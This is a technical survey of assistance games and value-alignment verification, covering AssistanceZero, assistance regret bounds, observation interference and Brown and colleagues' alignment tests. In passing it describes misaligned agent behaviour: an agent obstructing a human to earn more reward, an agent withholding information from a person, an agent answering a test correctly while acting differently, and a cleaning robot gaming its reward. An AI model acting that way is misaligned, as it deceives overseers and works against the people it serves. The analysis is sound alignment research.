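With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house and the human did 21% less work. The assistant did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. We don't know how far it is from optimal, because the experiments compared it only with other assistants and with no help.

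The best PPO variant received reward only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the agent might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### From simulated humans to real ones

Before testing the assistant with people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. Two of the models only maximised reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rationally. These two completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. They also predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. These results are evidence against using the Boltzmann model for long tasks made of many small steps, although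 the experiment tested only one approximation to it.

Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. At best, they finished 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The most useful model was piKL, a hybrid that runs a tree search but stays close to what the imitation model would do. It completed 26% of a house after three minutes and 91% after 20.

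Sixteen people then played with an AssistanceZero assistant trained with this hybrid. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks and it broke the other misplaced ones.

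The imitator was a fairly weak baseline, because its examples of a human helper came from only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on people's ratings of its behaviour, the usual method for chatbots, because that method doesn't transfer easily to this game. The participants were copying a blueprint on the screen, so each of them knew θ exactly and it never changed. The study is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal from what a person does, but the experimenters supplied the goal, and people's own preferences may be less definite.

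### Assistance regret

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee about how good its help will be. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game, in which both players learn as they go. It lasts for T rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The human sees the θ for that round and takes an action.
2. The agent sees the action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, from 0 to 1, and the agent sees how much it was.

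In CIRL, the agent never sees the reward. Only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next, so the game can't represent a long task such as building a house.

For example, suppose a person wants tea, coffee or juice each day but can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice. The agent brings one drink, and the reward is 1 if it's the right one. Over 100 days, the person wants tea 50 times, coffee 30 times and juice 20 times. The benchmark is the best joint policy in hindsight, the fixed pair of policies that would have earned the most over those 100 days. The person would ring once for tea and twice for coffee, or the reverse, and the agent would bring the matching drink, for a total reward of 80. If the players earned 70, their assistance regret is 10.

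This standard is stricter than requiring the agent to respond as well as it can to the person's behavior. If the person rings at random, the agent's best option is to bring tea every day, which earns 50. The assistance regret is still 30, because the benchmark is what the two could earn if they agreed on a code.

The guarantees, however, use only a fraction α of the benchmark:

α-assistance regret = α × (best total in hindsight) − (total earned)

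The fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. In the example, this lowers the target from 80 to 50.6, so an agent that ignores the bell and always brings tea has a regret of only 0.6. Near-optimality in this sense may therefore be a weak guarantee.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in every game. In one kind of game, the person has k buttons, and the agent must assign each button one of many trays, each holding some of the things the person might want. The best assignment uses the k trays that together satisfy the most wishes, and finding them is known as the maximum coverage problem. A greedy method, which always adds the tray that satisfies the most new wishes, closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total with each choice. After k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which is always less than 1/e, so the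 method achieves more than 1 − 1/e of it. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. An efficient learner that beat this fraction in every assistance game could also beat it on these coverage problems. That is impossible unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Many individual games are much easier, including the one with the bell.

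Even reaching 63% is difficult because there are so many pairs of policies. The bell game has 72, and a game with ten preferences and ten actions for each player has 10^20. The method treats the agent's policy as a menu whose items each pair a human action with the agent's response, and the human picks the item that best suits their current θ. The more the menu already offers, the less a new item adds, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with this property.

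The two players' policies still have to match. The human plans for both players with an algorithm that rarely changes the plan, then plays the human's part. The agent separately tracks how well its responses to each human action have worked, and it adapts quickly when the plan changes. The total regret is roughly the regret of the plans plus the agent's losses while it adapts to each change.

If the players have no prior arrangement, this regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. If they share a code from the start that lets the human spell out a new policy for the agent, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and no method can do better, again ignoring logarithms. At both rates, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. After 10,000 rounds, for example, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and T^(1/2) is 100, or 0.01 per round.

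The first bound may take very many rounds to become useful, because it grows with the number of actions as well as with T. With ten actions for each player, its leading term is about 100 × T^(3/4), even without the logarithm and an unspecified constant. Since nobody can lose more than 1 per round, the bound is uninformative until T passes 100 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

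The agent needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, but the human has to know the reward for every combination of actions and follow a specific optimisation algorithm. Few people seem likely to do this, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a human who learns in some other way.

### Preferences that change during play

In this game θ can change arbitrarily from round to round, but the whole sequence of values must be fixed before play starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this restriction, there are games in which every learning method's regret grows in proportion to T.

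The bell game shows why. For each number of rings, the agent can have a better than even chance of bringing at most one drink. There are only two signals, so however the person rings, the agent gets at least one of the three drinks right no more than half the time. If the person wants such a drink in every round, the players earn at most T/2 on average. In hindsight, a code that left out the least wanted drink would have earned at least 2T/3, so the regret is at least T/6, however long they play. The players would do better if they could flip a coin together and switch codes at the same time, but they choose independently.

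That result applies to regret against the full benchmark. When regret is measured against 63% of the benchmark, the same argument requires at least five drinks and four signals. The argument also relies on preferences that change in the most awkward way possible, which a real person's tastes probably wouldn't. But the guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose conduct affects what people want, even if the effect isn't hostile.

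### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the players can reach the full optimum with little computation. In their block-stacking game, shape A needs the next two blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the first block and the agent places the second. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. As before, the agent initially gives A a probability of 1/4, which is too low for an IRL agent ever to build it.

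The solution starts with a human who simply does the task, and an agent that learns from this human by IRL but chooses its own actions with some noise. A second human anticipates how that agent will respond to each move. The agent that actually plays interprets what it sees as the moves of this second human.

Suppose the noisy agent has β = 1. After a block at the side, it still favours B and puts its own block at the side only 40% of the time. A human who wants A can expect a reward of 0.80 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. A human who wants B can expect 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The first human therefore starts at the side and the second on top, so a block at the side now shows that the human wants A. Without the noise, the IRL agent would always take its best action and finish B after either move, so each human would be indifferent between the two.

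According to the theorem, this one round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any "action-separable" game. In such a game, every goal has at least one signalling action that it shares with no other goal, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, so the players can still do as well as if the agent had known the goal from the start. Checking whether a game is action-separable and finding the solution takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

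The human must therefore have at least as many actions as there are goals. This requirement excludes the Minecraft game, which has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, and the office-supply game, where the human has three actions and θ can take any value from 0 to 1.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that an agent that expects teaching gives the human more control, even if its model of the human is inaccurate. In their example, such an agent lets the human get either shape from any starting belief, a property they call "corrigible". The table gives the average reward if the human wants A a quarter of the time and both agents know this.

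| | Human who teaches | Human who just does the task |
|---|---|---|
| IRL agent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent that expects teaching | 2 | 1.25 |

A human who wants B and isn't thinking about signals will put the first block at the side half the time. The agent that expects teaching then infers that the human wants A and builds the wrong shape. This agrees with the result in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that wrongly expecting a human to teach can make an agent less helpful. People gain control over the agent only if they know how it will interpret their actions.

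### When the players see different things

In all these games, both players can see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* drops this assumption. Its games add a set of possible observations for each player, and a rule for how likely each observation is given the new state and both actions. Each player must choose actions using only their own history of observations, so the agent may know things that the human doesn't. Finding an optimal pair of policies is again NEXP-hard in general.

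The paper examines whether an agent that shares the human's reward exactly would ever hide anything from them. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given the human strictly more information.

Even when the human acts optimally, an optimal agent sometimes has to interfere with what the human sees, because it has private information and no other way to convey it. The paper reconciles this with the classic result that free information can't hurt a decision-maker by considering the agent's whole policy rather than single actions. It proves that there is always an optimal pair of human and agent policies in which the agent's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, though that pair may depend on a code that no real person would think of.

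Other reasons to interfere come from the human's limitations. If the human picks whatever gives the best immediate reward, the agent may hide something to learn about the human's preferences from their choice. This reason disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the agent directly what they prefer.

An agent may also have reason to withhold information from a Boltzmann-rational human. Suppose an umbrella is worth 2 in light rain and 6 in heavy rain, and the two are equally likely. A human with β = 1 who knows that the rain is light leaves the umbrella behind 12% of the time. If they know only that it's raining, the umbrella's expected value is 4 and they leave it behind 2% of the time. Their average reward is 3.87 if the agent tells them which kind of rain it is and 3.93 if it doesn't, so the agent does better in the game by not telling them. If the model is wrong and the person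 would take an umbrella in any rain, withholding the information has no benefit.

The paper calls this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty. A well-calibrated prior over the possible policies is also enough, but most people who use an AI assistant probably have neither that prior nor knowledge of the policy.

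Even in these games, the human knows θ perfectly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a human who is still learning what they like by trying things, while the agent decides what they actually get. It gives conditions under which the two can reliably learn together, and a lower bound on what the agent loses by assuming the human's choices are already roughly optimal.

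## Epsilon-value alignment and the exact test for it

People who buy a household robot usually had no part in training it. Assistance games describe how an agent and a person could work well together, but they don't give the buyer a way to check the robot. Brown and colleagues propose a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that a person could ask any agent, regardless of who built it, to find out whether it is aligned with them.

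Such a test needs a standard. In their definition, a policy π is ε-value aligned with a human in an environment E if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s in E,

where both values are sums of the human's reward. The left-hand side is the policy's regret when it starts from s. If the condition holds with ε = 0, the policy is exactly value aligned. Regret is never negative, so exact alignment means that the policy is optimal wherever it starts.

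### Every state, one environment, no motives

The condition must hold in every state, which makes it stricter than some earlier measures. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018), by two of the same authors, averages regret over the states in which a task might start. Suppose the room is clean at the start of 99 days in 100 and dirty at the start of the other. The idle agent, which always rests, then has an average regret of 0.01 × 6.3 = 0.063. Under the later definition, it fails at any tolerance below 9, because its regret in a half-vacuumed room is 9. The average is a fair summary for a household with those odds, but if the room started dirty every other day, the same agent would average 3.15. A condition on every state can be applied without knowing the odds.

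The regret from a state also includes later losses, so small errors add up. Each time the dithering agent tosses its coin in a dirty room, it loses 0.315 on average, half of the 0.63 it loses when it delays by a step. Because it sometimes has to toss again, its average total loss is 0.57.

The definition is limited to one environment because the value of an action depends on what it leads to. It ignores the agent's motives, so it covers any kind of agent. But a tester who knows nothing about how an agent makes decisions can't infer anything about its behaviour in one state from its behaviour in another, so an exact test would have to check every state. A shorter test needs an assumption that connects the agent's answers to the rest of its behaviour.

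Brown and colleagues state the problem of designing a test as an optimisation. Find the smallest test T for which

- any agent that is not ε-value aligned passes with a probability of at most δ_fpr (the false-positive rate);
- any agent that is ε-value aligned fails with a probability of at most δ_fnr (the false-negative rate).

A test must limit both error rates, because a test that every agent passes has no false negatives and a test that every agent fails has no false positives. The two rates alone don't determine how likely it is that an agent that passes is aligned. If only one candidate in 100 is aligned, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives will pass that one and about five of the others. The exact test avoids this problem by aiming for no false positives.

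### When a rational agent is aligned

The exact test assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′ of its own. The tester can then examine R′ instead of checking the agent's behaviour state by state.

A reward function may have several optimal policies, and the tester doesn't know which one the agent will follow. This doesn't matter if all of them are good for the human. A rational agent is therefore exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under the human's reward R:

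OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

The aligned reward set of R contains every R′ that meets this condition. The agent's reward can differ from the human's, and so can its set of optimal policies. For example, once the room is clean, the human doesn't mind whether the agent works or rests. If the agent strictly prefers to rest at that point, it has fewer optimal policies than the human would accept, but all of them are acceptable.

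The direction of the condition matters. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the consistent reward set of the human's best policy, but it isn't enough for R′ to be in that set. Membership shows only that the agent has no reason to depart from the human's policy. Even the all-zero reward is a member, and it gives the agent no reason to follow that policy.

### Turning rewards into inequalities

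To make the condition testable, Brown and colleagues assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. If φ(s) lists the features of a state, the human's reward is R(s) = w·φ(s) and the agent's is R′(s) = w′·φ(s), so the two rewards differ only in their weights. Abbeel and Ng made the same kind of assumption about an expert driver in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their features include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. Although they can drive competently, they don't believe they could write down the weights for "driving well".

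With such a reward, one can compute a policy's value from feature totals instead of adding up rewards step by step. Let Φ(s, a) be the vector of expected feature counts, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the human's optimal policy. Multiplying these counts by the human's weights and summing gives the human's Q-value for the action. Using the agent's weights instead gives the value of the same behavior under the agent's reward.

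Suppose action a is optimal for the human in state s and action b is not. The agent agrees with the human about this pair, assuming the human's policy afterwards, if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each combination of a state, an optimal action and a non-optimal action gives one half-space.

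For example, suppose an agent can immediately bring a human either one cooked meal or two snacks. The features are the numbers of meals and snacks, so the difference in feature counts is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2). The human's weights are (3, 1), so the meal is worth 3 and the two snacks together are worth 2.

| Agent's weights | Meal | Two snacks | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 5 | 4 | 1 | Pass |
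| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | Fail |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Fail |

The first agent passes even though it values a meal at 2.5 snacks and the human values a meal at 3. The difference would matter in an environment that offered a choice between four meals and 11 snacks, where the human would prefer the meals, by 12 to 11, and the agent would prefer the snacks, by 22 to 20.

The second agent is on the boundary. The human's policy of choosing the meal is optimal under this agent's reward, (2, 1), so that reward belongs to the consistent reward set. But choosing the snacks is also optimal for this agent, and would give the human 1 less reward. If the agent always happens to choose the meal, its policy is exactly aligned by the definition, but the agent still fails the test because its reward doesn't guarantee that choice.

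Weights of (2, 1) are a counterexample to Brown and Niekum's earlier claim that any reward in the consistent set that isn't constant across all states leads to no loss. With these weights, the agent loses 0.5 on average if it splits its choices equally between tied actions, as Brown and Niekum assume. Strict inequalities exclude both this case and the all-zero reward.

### Why the inequalities are enough

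If the agent's weights lie inside all of these half-spaces, its reward is in the aligned reward set (Brown et al., Lemma 1). The proof is easiest to follow when the human has exactly one best action in each state.

1. Let π be the human's optimal policy, and suppose the agent considers following π. The inequalities say that, by the agent's own reward, departing from π for a single step and then returning to it makes things worse in every state.
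2. A policy that no single-step departure can improve satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so π is optimal under the agent's reward.
3. Every departure is strictly worse, so no other action is optimal in any state. A rational agent must therefore follow π, which is optimal for the human.

In this case the converse also holds. If the agent's reward is in the aligned set, π must be the only optimal policy for that reward, and all the inequalities hold. The test therefore correctly classifies every reward as aligned or not.

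If the human is indifferent between some actions, the inequalities aren't always enough. Suppose a robot can go through a left-hand door to fetch an item worth 2 to the human, or through a right-hand door to a room with a red box and a blue box, each worth 1. It can bring back only one item, and there is no discounting. The human prefers the left-hand door but is indifferent between the boxes. If the feature counts come from an optimal policy that would take the red box, an agent that values the left-hand item at 2, the red box at 1 and the blue box at 10 satisfies the inequality for the doors, because 2 is more than 1. But it will go right and take the blue box, with a regret of 1.

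Averaging over the tied actions doesn't solve the problem. With values of 2, 1 and 2.5, the boxes average 1.75, so the agent still passes the test and still chooses the blue one. A safe repair is to require the inequalities to hold for every way of breaking the human's ties. This would catch both agents, but it would also fail some aligned agents whose preferences among the tied actions are harmless. The test needs no repair if tied actions lead to the same feature counts, because the agent is then indifferent wherever the human is.

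### The whole test for the room

The room is small enough to write out the full test. Take being dirty, being in the middle of vacuuming and being clean as three features, with agent weights d, v and c. At γ = 0.9, working in a dirty room has feature counts of (1, 0.9, 8.1), and resting for a step first has (1.9, 0.81, 7.29). The difference is (−0.9, 0.09, 0.81). The same calculation for a half-vacuumed room gives (−0.9, −0.81, 1.71). Both actions keep a clean room clean, so that state adds no condition. After rescaling, the test is

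- dirty room: −10d + v + 9c > 0;
- half-vacuumed room: −10d − 9v + 19c > 0.

The human's weights are (0, −2, 1), which give 7 and 37 on the two conditions. An agent with weights (0, 0, 1) ignores noise and passes with 9 and 19. An agent with weights (0, −10, 1) penalizes noise far more than the human does and fails the first condition with −1, because it would leave the room dirty.

The second condition rules out an agent whose reward for vacuuming is too high. With weights of (0, 3, 1), the agent passes the first condition with 12 but fails the second with −8. It would stop halfway, let the room get dirty and start again, forever, because from the half-vacuumed state this loop is worth about 15.8 to it and finishing is worth only 12. The robot that dumps out its dirt to clean it up again fails in much the same way, but here the tester can find the failure from the weights without waiting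 for it to happen.

### Four ways of asking

The tester needs some access to the agent's reward. According to Theorem 1, the tester can verify alignment exactly and efficiently with any of four kinds of question if the agent is rational and shares its features with the human.

| What the tester asks for | How the tester reaches a verdict | Answers needed for the room |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | Put them into the inequalities | 1 (a list of three weights) |
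| Its reward in chosen states | Solve linear equations for the weights | 3 |
| Its Q-values and state values | Work out the rewards, then the weights | 4 |
| Its preference between two courses of events | Treat each answer as an inequality | 2 |

Asking for the weights takes a single query, however large the environment is. A tester who can only ask for the reward in particular states needs to ask about as many states as there are linearly independent features. Abbeel and Ng experimented with a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, where every square in a region gave the same reward. For an agent with a reward of that form, 64 questions would reveal the reward of every square.

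The third method uses the definition of a Q-value as the present reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If an agent reports a Q-value of 6.3 for working in a dirty room and a value of 7 for the half-vacuumed state, and the discount factor is 0.9, its reward for a dirty room must be 6.3 − 0.9 × 7 = 0. If an action can lead to several states, the tester needs the value and probability of each.

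Preferences provide less information, because each answer gives only the sign of a difference, but the tester doesn't have to ask for numbers. In the room-cleaning example, the tester could ask whether the agent would rather start cleaning now or wait a step, and whether, halfway through, it would rather finish or go back and start again. These two questions correspond exactly to the two inequalities.

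A larger environment can have a huge number of half-spaces. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 squares and four moves, so if each square had one best move there would be 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 comparisons. But many half-spaces repeat each other or follow from others, and linear programming can find the redundant ones. The tester needs at most one preference question for each remaining half-space, as long as there are courses of events whose feature counts differ in the right way.

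The choice of question also matters. Brown and Niekum studied the related problem of teaching a reward with as few demonstrations as possible. In their six-square grid, squares are white or grey, and the best policy avoids the grey one. One demonstration doesn't rule out the two colours having equal weights. Another, starting in the top right-hand corner, reveals as much about the weights as the full policy would. Brown and Niekum treat choosing demonstrations as a set cover problem, in which each demonstration covers some of the half-spaces and the chosen ones must together cover them all. A greedy method finds an approximate solution.

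### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate preference questions with a small island, a grid of land squares surrounded by water, with a goal where the task ends. The human wants the agent to reach the goal without going into the water. Two questions are enough to test the agent. One asks it to choose between going to the goal and visiting more land squares, and the other between land and water.

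It may seem surprising that two answers can settle what the agent would do on every square. Suppose the agent's reward is g for the goal, l for each step on land and b for each step in water. Let K = l/(1 − γ), which is what walking on land for ever is worth to the agent. A route that reaches the goal after D steps and spends a discounted total of W steps in the water is then worth

K + γ^D · (g − K) − W · (l − b).

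Only the length of the route and the time in the water vary. If g is greater than K, the agent prefers shorter routes, and if l is greater than b, it prefers drier ones. So if the human's best route from each square is both the shortest and the driest available, an agent that meets these two conditions always agrees with the human.

Each of the two questions tests one condition. A choice between going straight to the goal and wandering on land first depends only on whether g is greater than K. A choice between two equally long routes, one of them through water, depends only on whether l is greater than b.

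An agent can fail the first question even if its reward looks reasonable. Suppose it gets 5 for reaching the goal and 1 for each step on land, with γ = 0.9. Then K is 10, so the agent prefers to keep walking forever. From next to the goal, going straight there is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, while taking two extra steps first is worth about 6.4.

Two questions wouldn't always be enough if the island had shortcuts through the water. The human and the agent could then agree that water is bad and that shorter routes are better, but disagree about how many steps a swim has to save to be worth it. The tester would need at least one more question about that tradeoff.

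The exact test assumes that the agent's answers come from the reward it actually optimises. This is reasonable if the tester can read the weights in the agent's program. It is a much stronger assumption if the agent composes the answers itself, because an agent that gives the right answers but acts differently would pass. Brown and colleagues also develop black-box tests, which use the agent's actions and don't require access to its reward.

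### Tolerances, scales and unreachable states

With a positive tolerance, the verdict depends on the scale of the human's reward. If the weights for meals and snacks are (30, 10) instead of (3, 1), the regret from bringing snacks rises from 1 to 10, so an agent that brings them passes at a tolerance of 2 with the smaller weights and fails with the larger ones. (Adding the same amount to the reward of every state wouldn't change the regret, because it changes the value of every policy equally.)

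The exact test doesn't have this problem because it uses only the signs of the differences, but someone has to set the scale for the approximate standard.

One option is to limit the size of the rewards. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 and that each feature lies between 0 and 1. No reward can then exceed 1 in absolute value, and no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Their learning algorithm guarantees a policy within ε of the expert's performance for any true weights that meet this condition. The limit prevents anyone from inflating the rewards, but dividing all of a human's weights by 100 still satisfies it and divides the regret of any policy by 100.

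Scaling the rewards so that the largest has magnitude 1 removes that freedom but creates another problem. In the room, the largest reward in magnitude is −2, so dividing by 2 reduces the idle agent's worst regret from 9 to 4.5. But the description of the room could also include a flood, with a reward of −200 per step, that neither the idle agent nor the best policy would ever cause. The rewards would then have to be divided by 200, and the idle agent's regret in a half-vacuumed room would fall to 0.045. That is 100 times smaller, even though the agent's behavior is the same. Researchers who study the distance between reward functions are looking for better ways to compare rewards on a common scale.

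The definition covers every state, including those the agent never reaches. Suppose an agent keeps the room clean and never leaves a tap running, but would do nothing if it found the room flooded. If a flood can start no other way, this flaw will never reduce the human's reward. The agent still fails the definition at any tolerance smaller than its regret in the flooded state, and the exact test must include inequalities for that state too.

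Whether this test is too strict depends on how much one trusts the description of the environment. A visitor might leave the tap running, and an agent that had looked perfect for years would then let the water rise. But if a flood is impossible, the test may reject a useful agent for no practical reason. Limiting the test to states the agent can reach would solve that, but identifying those states would rely on the same description, which might be wrong.

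### Do the human and the agent share features?

Linear rewards can still represent nonlinear preferences because, as Brown and Niekum note, the features can themselves be nonlinear functions of the state. For example, if a second snack is worth much less than the first, one could add a feature for having at least one snack. Brown and colleagues make the same point in the later paper and add that a program could learn suitable features from raw observations.

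This is a good reply to the objection about linearity. In a finite environment, each state can even have its own feature, which makes any reward that depends only on the state linear. Using one feature per state requires more questions, because there are more weights. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the number of weights would rise from 64 to 16,384.

The exact test doesn't answer the objection that the two parties may not have the same features. Suppose the agent with weights of (5, 2) for meals and snacks also dislikes walking to the kitchen, which lowers its reward by 3. Only the meal requires this walk. The agent values the meal at 5 − 3 = 2 and the snacks at 4, so it brings snacks. A tester who doesn't know about the third feature reads the two weights and passes the agent. A preference question about this choice would reveal the problem, but one about a meal and snacks that are both on the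 table would not.

Abbeel and Ng partly solve this problem for learning. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, their algorithm performs worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest difference. Passing the exact test does not guarantee a similar bound. An agent with weights of (2.01, 1) passes by a margin of 0.01, but a hidden penalty of 0.02 for bringing a meal is enough to make it choose the snacks. The human then loses 1, the same amount as with an agent whose weights favor the snacks.

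In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the tests from scratch and tried them on gridworlds with a wider range of actions and a nonlinear relation between features and reward. They report high accuracy and few false positives or false negatives with a minimal number of questions. This supports the claim that the method can handle more than simple linear rewards. But the experimenters chose the features of these simulated environments, so the results are weaker evidence about a household robot whose reward may depend on things its owner has never thought to list.

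## Testing alignment when the agent or the human cannot state a reward

The exact test requires an agent that truthfully reports its reward or preferences, and a human who knows their own reward. But a household robot may only be able to show what it does, and its owner may recognise good behaviour without being able to assign it a numerical reward. Brown and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time, and their guarantees get weaker each time.

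### What a finite number of observations can establish

Suppose the human knows their reward but the agent is a black box, so the tester can only put the agent in a state and see which action it takes. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment, even in a small environment.

The proof uses an agent that picks its actions at random. This agent isn't aligned, but it might pick an optimal action every time the tester checks. More generally, an agent that errs with probability p at each independent check passes n checks with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that errs 1% of the time passes 100 checks with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of passing falls below 5% at 299 checks, but an agent that errs 0.1% of the time would still pass all 299 with a probability of about 74%. For any fixed number of checks, some misaligned agent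 errs rarely enough to have a good chance of passing.

The difficulty comes from agents that randomise. If the tester knows that the agent always does the same thing in the same state, checking each state once is enough. An agent that rests 1% of the time in a dirty room and otherwise cleans it also fails the exact standard, though its regret is only about 0.006, which most owners would accept. The same error rate matters far more in a state where one mistake is a disaster, so the number of checks a state needs depends on how much harm a mistake there would do.

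### Choosing which states to ask about

Nobody can check every state of a large environment, so the tester wants the smallest set of states that reliably exposes misaligned agents. Brown and colleagues describe a direct search for this set. The tester computes the policies that many different rewards would produce, estimates how often each misaligned policy makes a visible mistake in each state, and tries larger and larger sets of states until one exposes every misaligned policy with the required probability. They reject this search as intractable because even 20 states can form more than a million sets.

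Even with unlimited computing power, the search would miss some misaligned agents, because it counts an action as a mistake only if that action alone loses more than ε in value. The agent from the exact test that minds noise so much that it never starts cleaning has a regret of 6.3 in a dirty room, but each refusal loses only 0.63. With a tolerance of 1, the search would never count a refusal as a mistake. The search can also wrongly fail an aligned agent. The dithering agent is aligned at a tolerance of 0.6, but it loses 0.63 whenever its coin flip picks the wrong action. The paper's claim that an aligned agent never takes such an action is true only of agents that don't randomise.

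The paper replaces the search with three heuristics that take less work. In each, the tester asks what the agent would do in a few chosen states and passes the agent if every answer is optimal for the human. An exactly aligned agent always passes, but a misaligned one may pass too.

The critical-states heuristic picks states where the best action is worth more than the average action by at least some threshold. In the room, this margin is about 0.3 when the floor is dirty, 1.7 when it is half vacuumed, and 0 when it is clean. With a threshold of 1, the tester would ask only about the half-vacuumed floor, and the agent that minds noise would pass because it finishes a job that someone else has started. With a threshold of 0.2, the tester would also ask about the dirty floor, where the agent would fail. The right threshold therefore depends on the scale of the human's reward. The method also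 wastes questions on states that test the same thing.

The machine-teaching heuristic uses Brown and Niekum's set-cover algorithm to find a few demonstrations that would teach the human's reward to an IRL learner. The tester then hides the actions in these demonstrations and asks the agent to fill them in. The half-space heuristic removes the redundant inequalities from the exact test, and the tester asks the agent for an action in each state that a remaining inequality came from. This needs few questions, but an action is weaker evidence than an inequality, because an agent can choose the right action for the wrong reason. The agent whose reward for vacuuming is too high correctly starts vacuuming a dirty floor, but only because it plans to stop halfway and start again.

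Brown and colleagues compared all these methods on random gridworlds that varied in size and number of reward features. For each combination, they generated 50 worlds, each with its own human reward, and sampled 50 other rewards to produce agents to test. Accuracy here means the share of misaligned agents that the test caught.

| What the tester asks for | Number of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
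| Reward weights | One | Perfect |
| Preferences between courses of events | More than one, but still few | Perfect |
| Actions in half-space states | Few, growing with the number of features | High, with some false positives |
| Actions along teaching demonstrations | More | Nearly perfect |
| Actions in critical states (threshold 0.2) | Most, growing with the size of the grid | Depends heavily on the threshold |

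The machine-teaching heuristic looks best for testing a black-box agent if the tester can ask many questions, and the half-space heuristic if the tester can ask only a few. But every agent in the comparison was optimising a randomly drawn reward, and such an agent probably disagrees with the human in many places. The results are therefore little evidence of how well either heuristic would test an agent whose only flaw is in a rarely visited part of the grid.

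### When the human has no numbers either

People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two things they prefer. Brown and colleagues use such preferences to build an alignment test in a driving simulator. Each question shows two possible paths for a car, given how another car moves. An algorithm chooses questions that should reveal as much as possible about the human's reward weights, and the human's answers produce a probability distribution over those weights. After some pruning, the questions become the test.

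The tester first removes duplicate questions. Next, the tester uses the mean of the inferred weights to estimate how much better one path is than the other, and drops questions where the difference is less than the tolerance ε. For example, if the difference is 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.5, an acceptable agent might well prefer the worse path. Finally, the tester removes any question whose answer follows from the others. An agent passes if it answers all the remaining questions as the human did.

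With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them kept only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. Collecting more answers consistently improved accuracy, but by very little after the first 50.

The accuracy figure measures agreement with a much longer quiz, not regret. The experimenters knew the simulated human's true reward and drew random rewards around it, adjusting the spread so that about half counted as aligned. A reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the true one on every sufficiently clear question in a pool of more than 1,000. Six questions gave the same verdicts as the full pool. But an agent can fail the longer quiz and still act optimally, because many questions compare two bad paths, and it can rank those wrongly without ever driving badly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the test too strict.

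With a real human, there is no true reward to compare against. In a small pilot study, Brown and colleagues answered the preference questions themselves. They then sampled rewards around the mean of the inferred distribution, computed the best path under each, and labelled the reward as aligned if the path looked reasonable. The test's agreement with these labels peaked at 72%, at a tolerance of around 1. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since they had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards.

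The paper calls the labelling procedure "unjustified", because a single path doesn't show what the agent would do in states that a sensible driver rarely reaches. When the test and the label disagree, the test, the label or the inferred reward might be wrong. The 72% is also the highest result across the tolerances tried, and it was not checked on fresh data. The pilot suggests that such a test can do better than chance with human answers, but it doesn't show how often the test would be right about regret.

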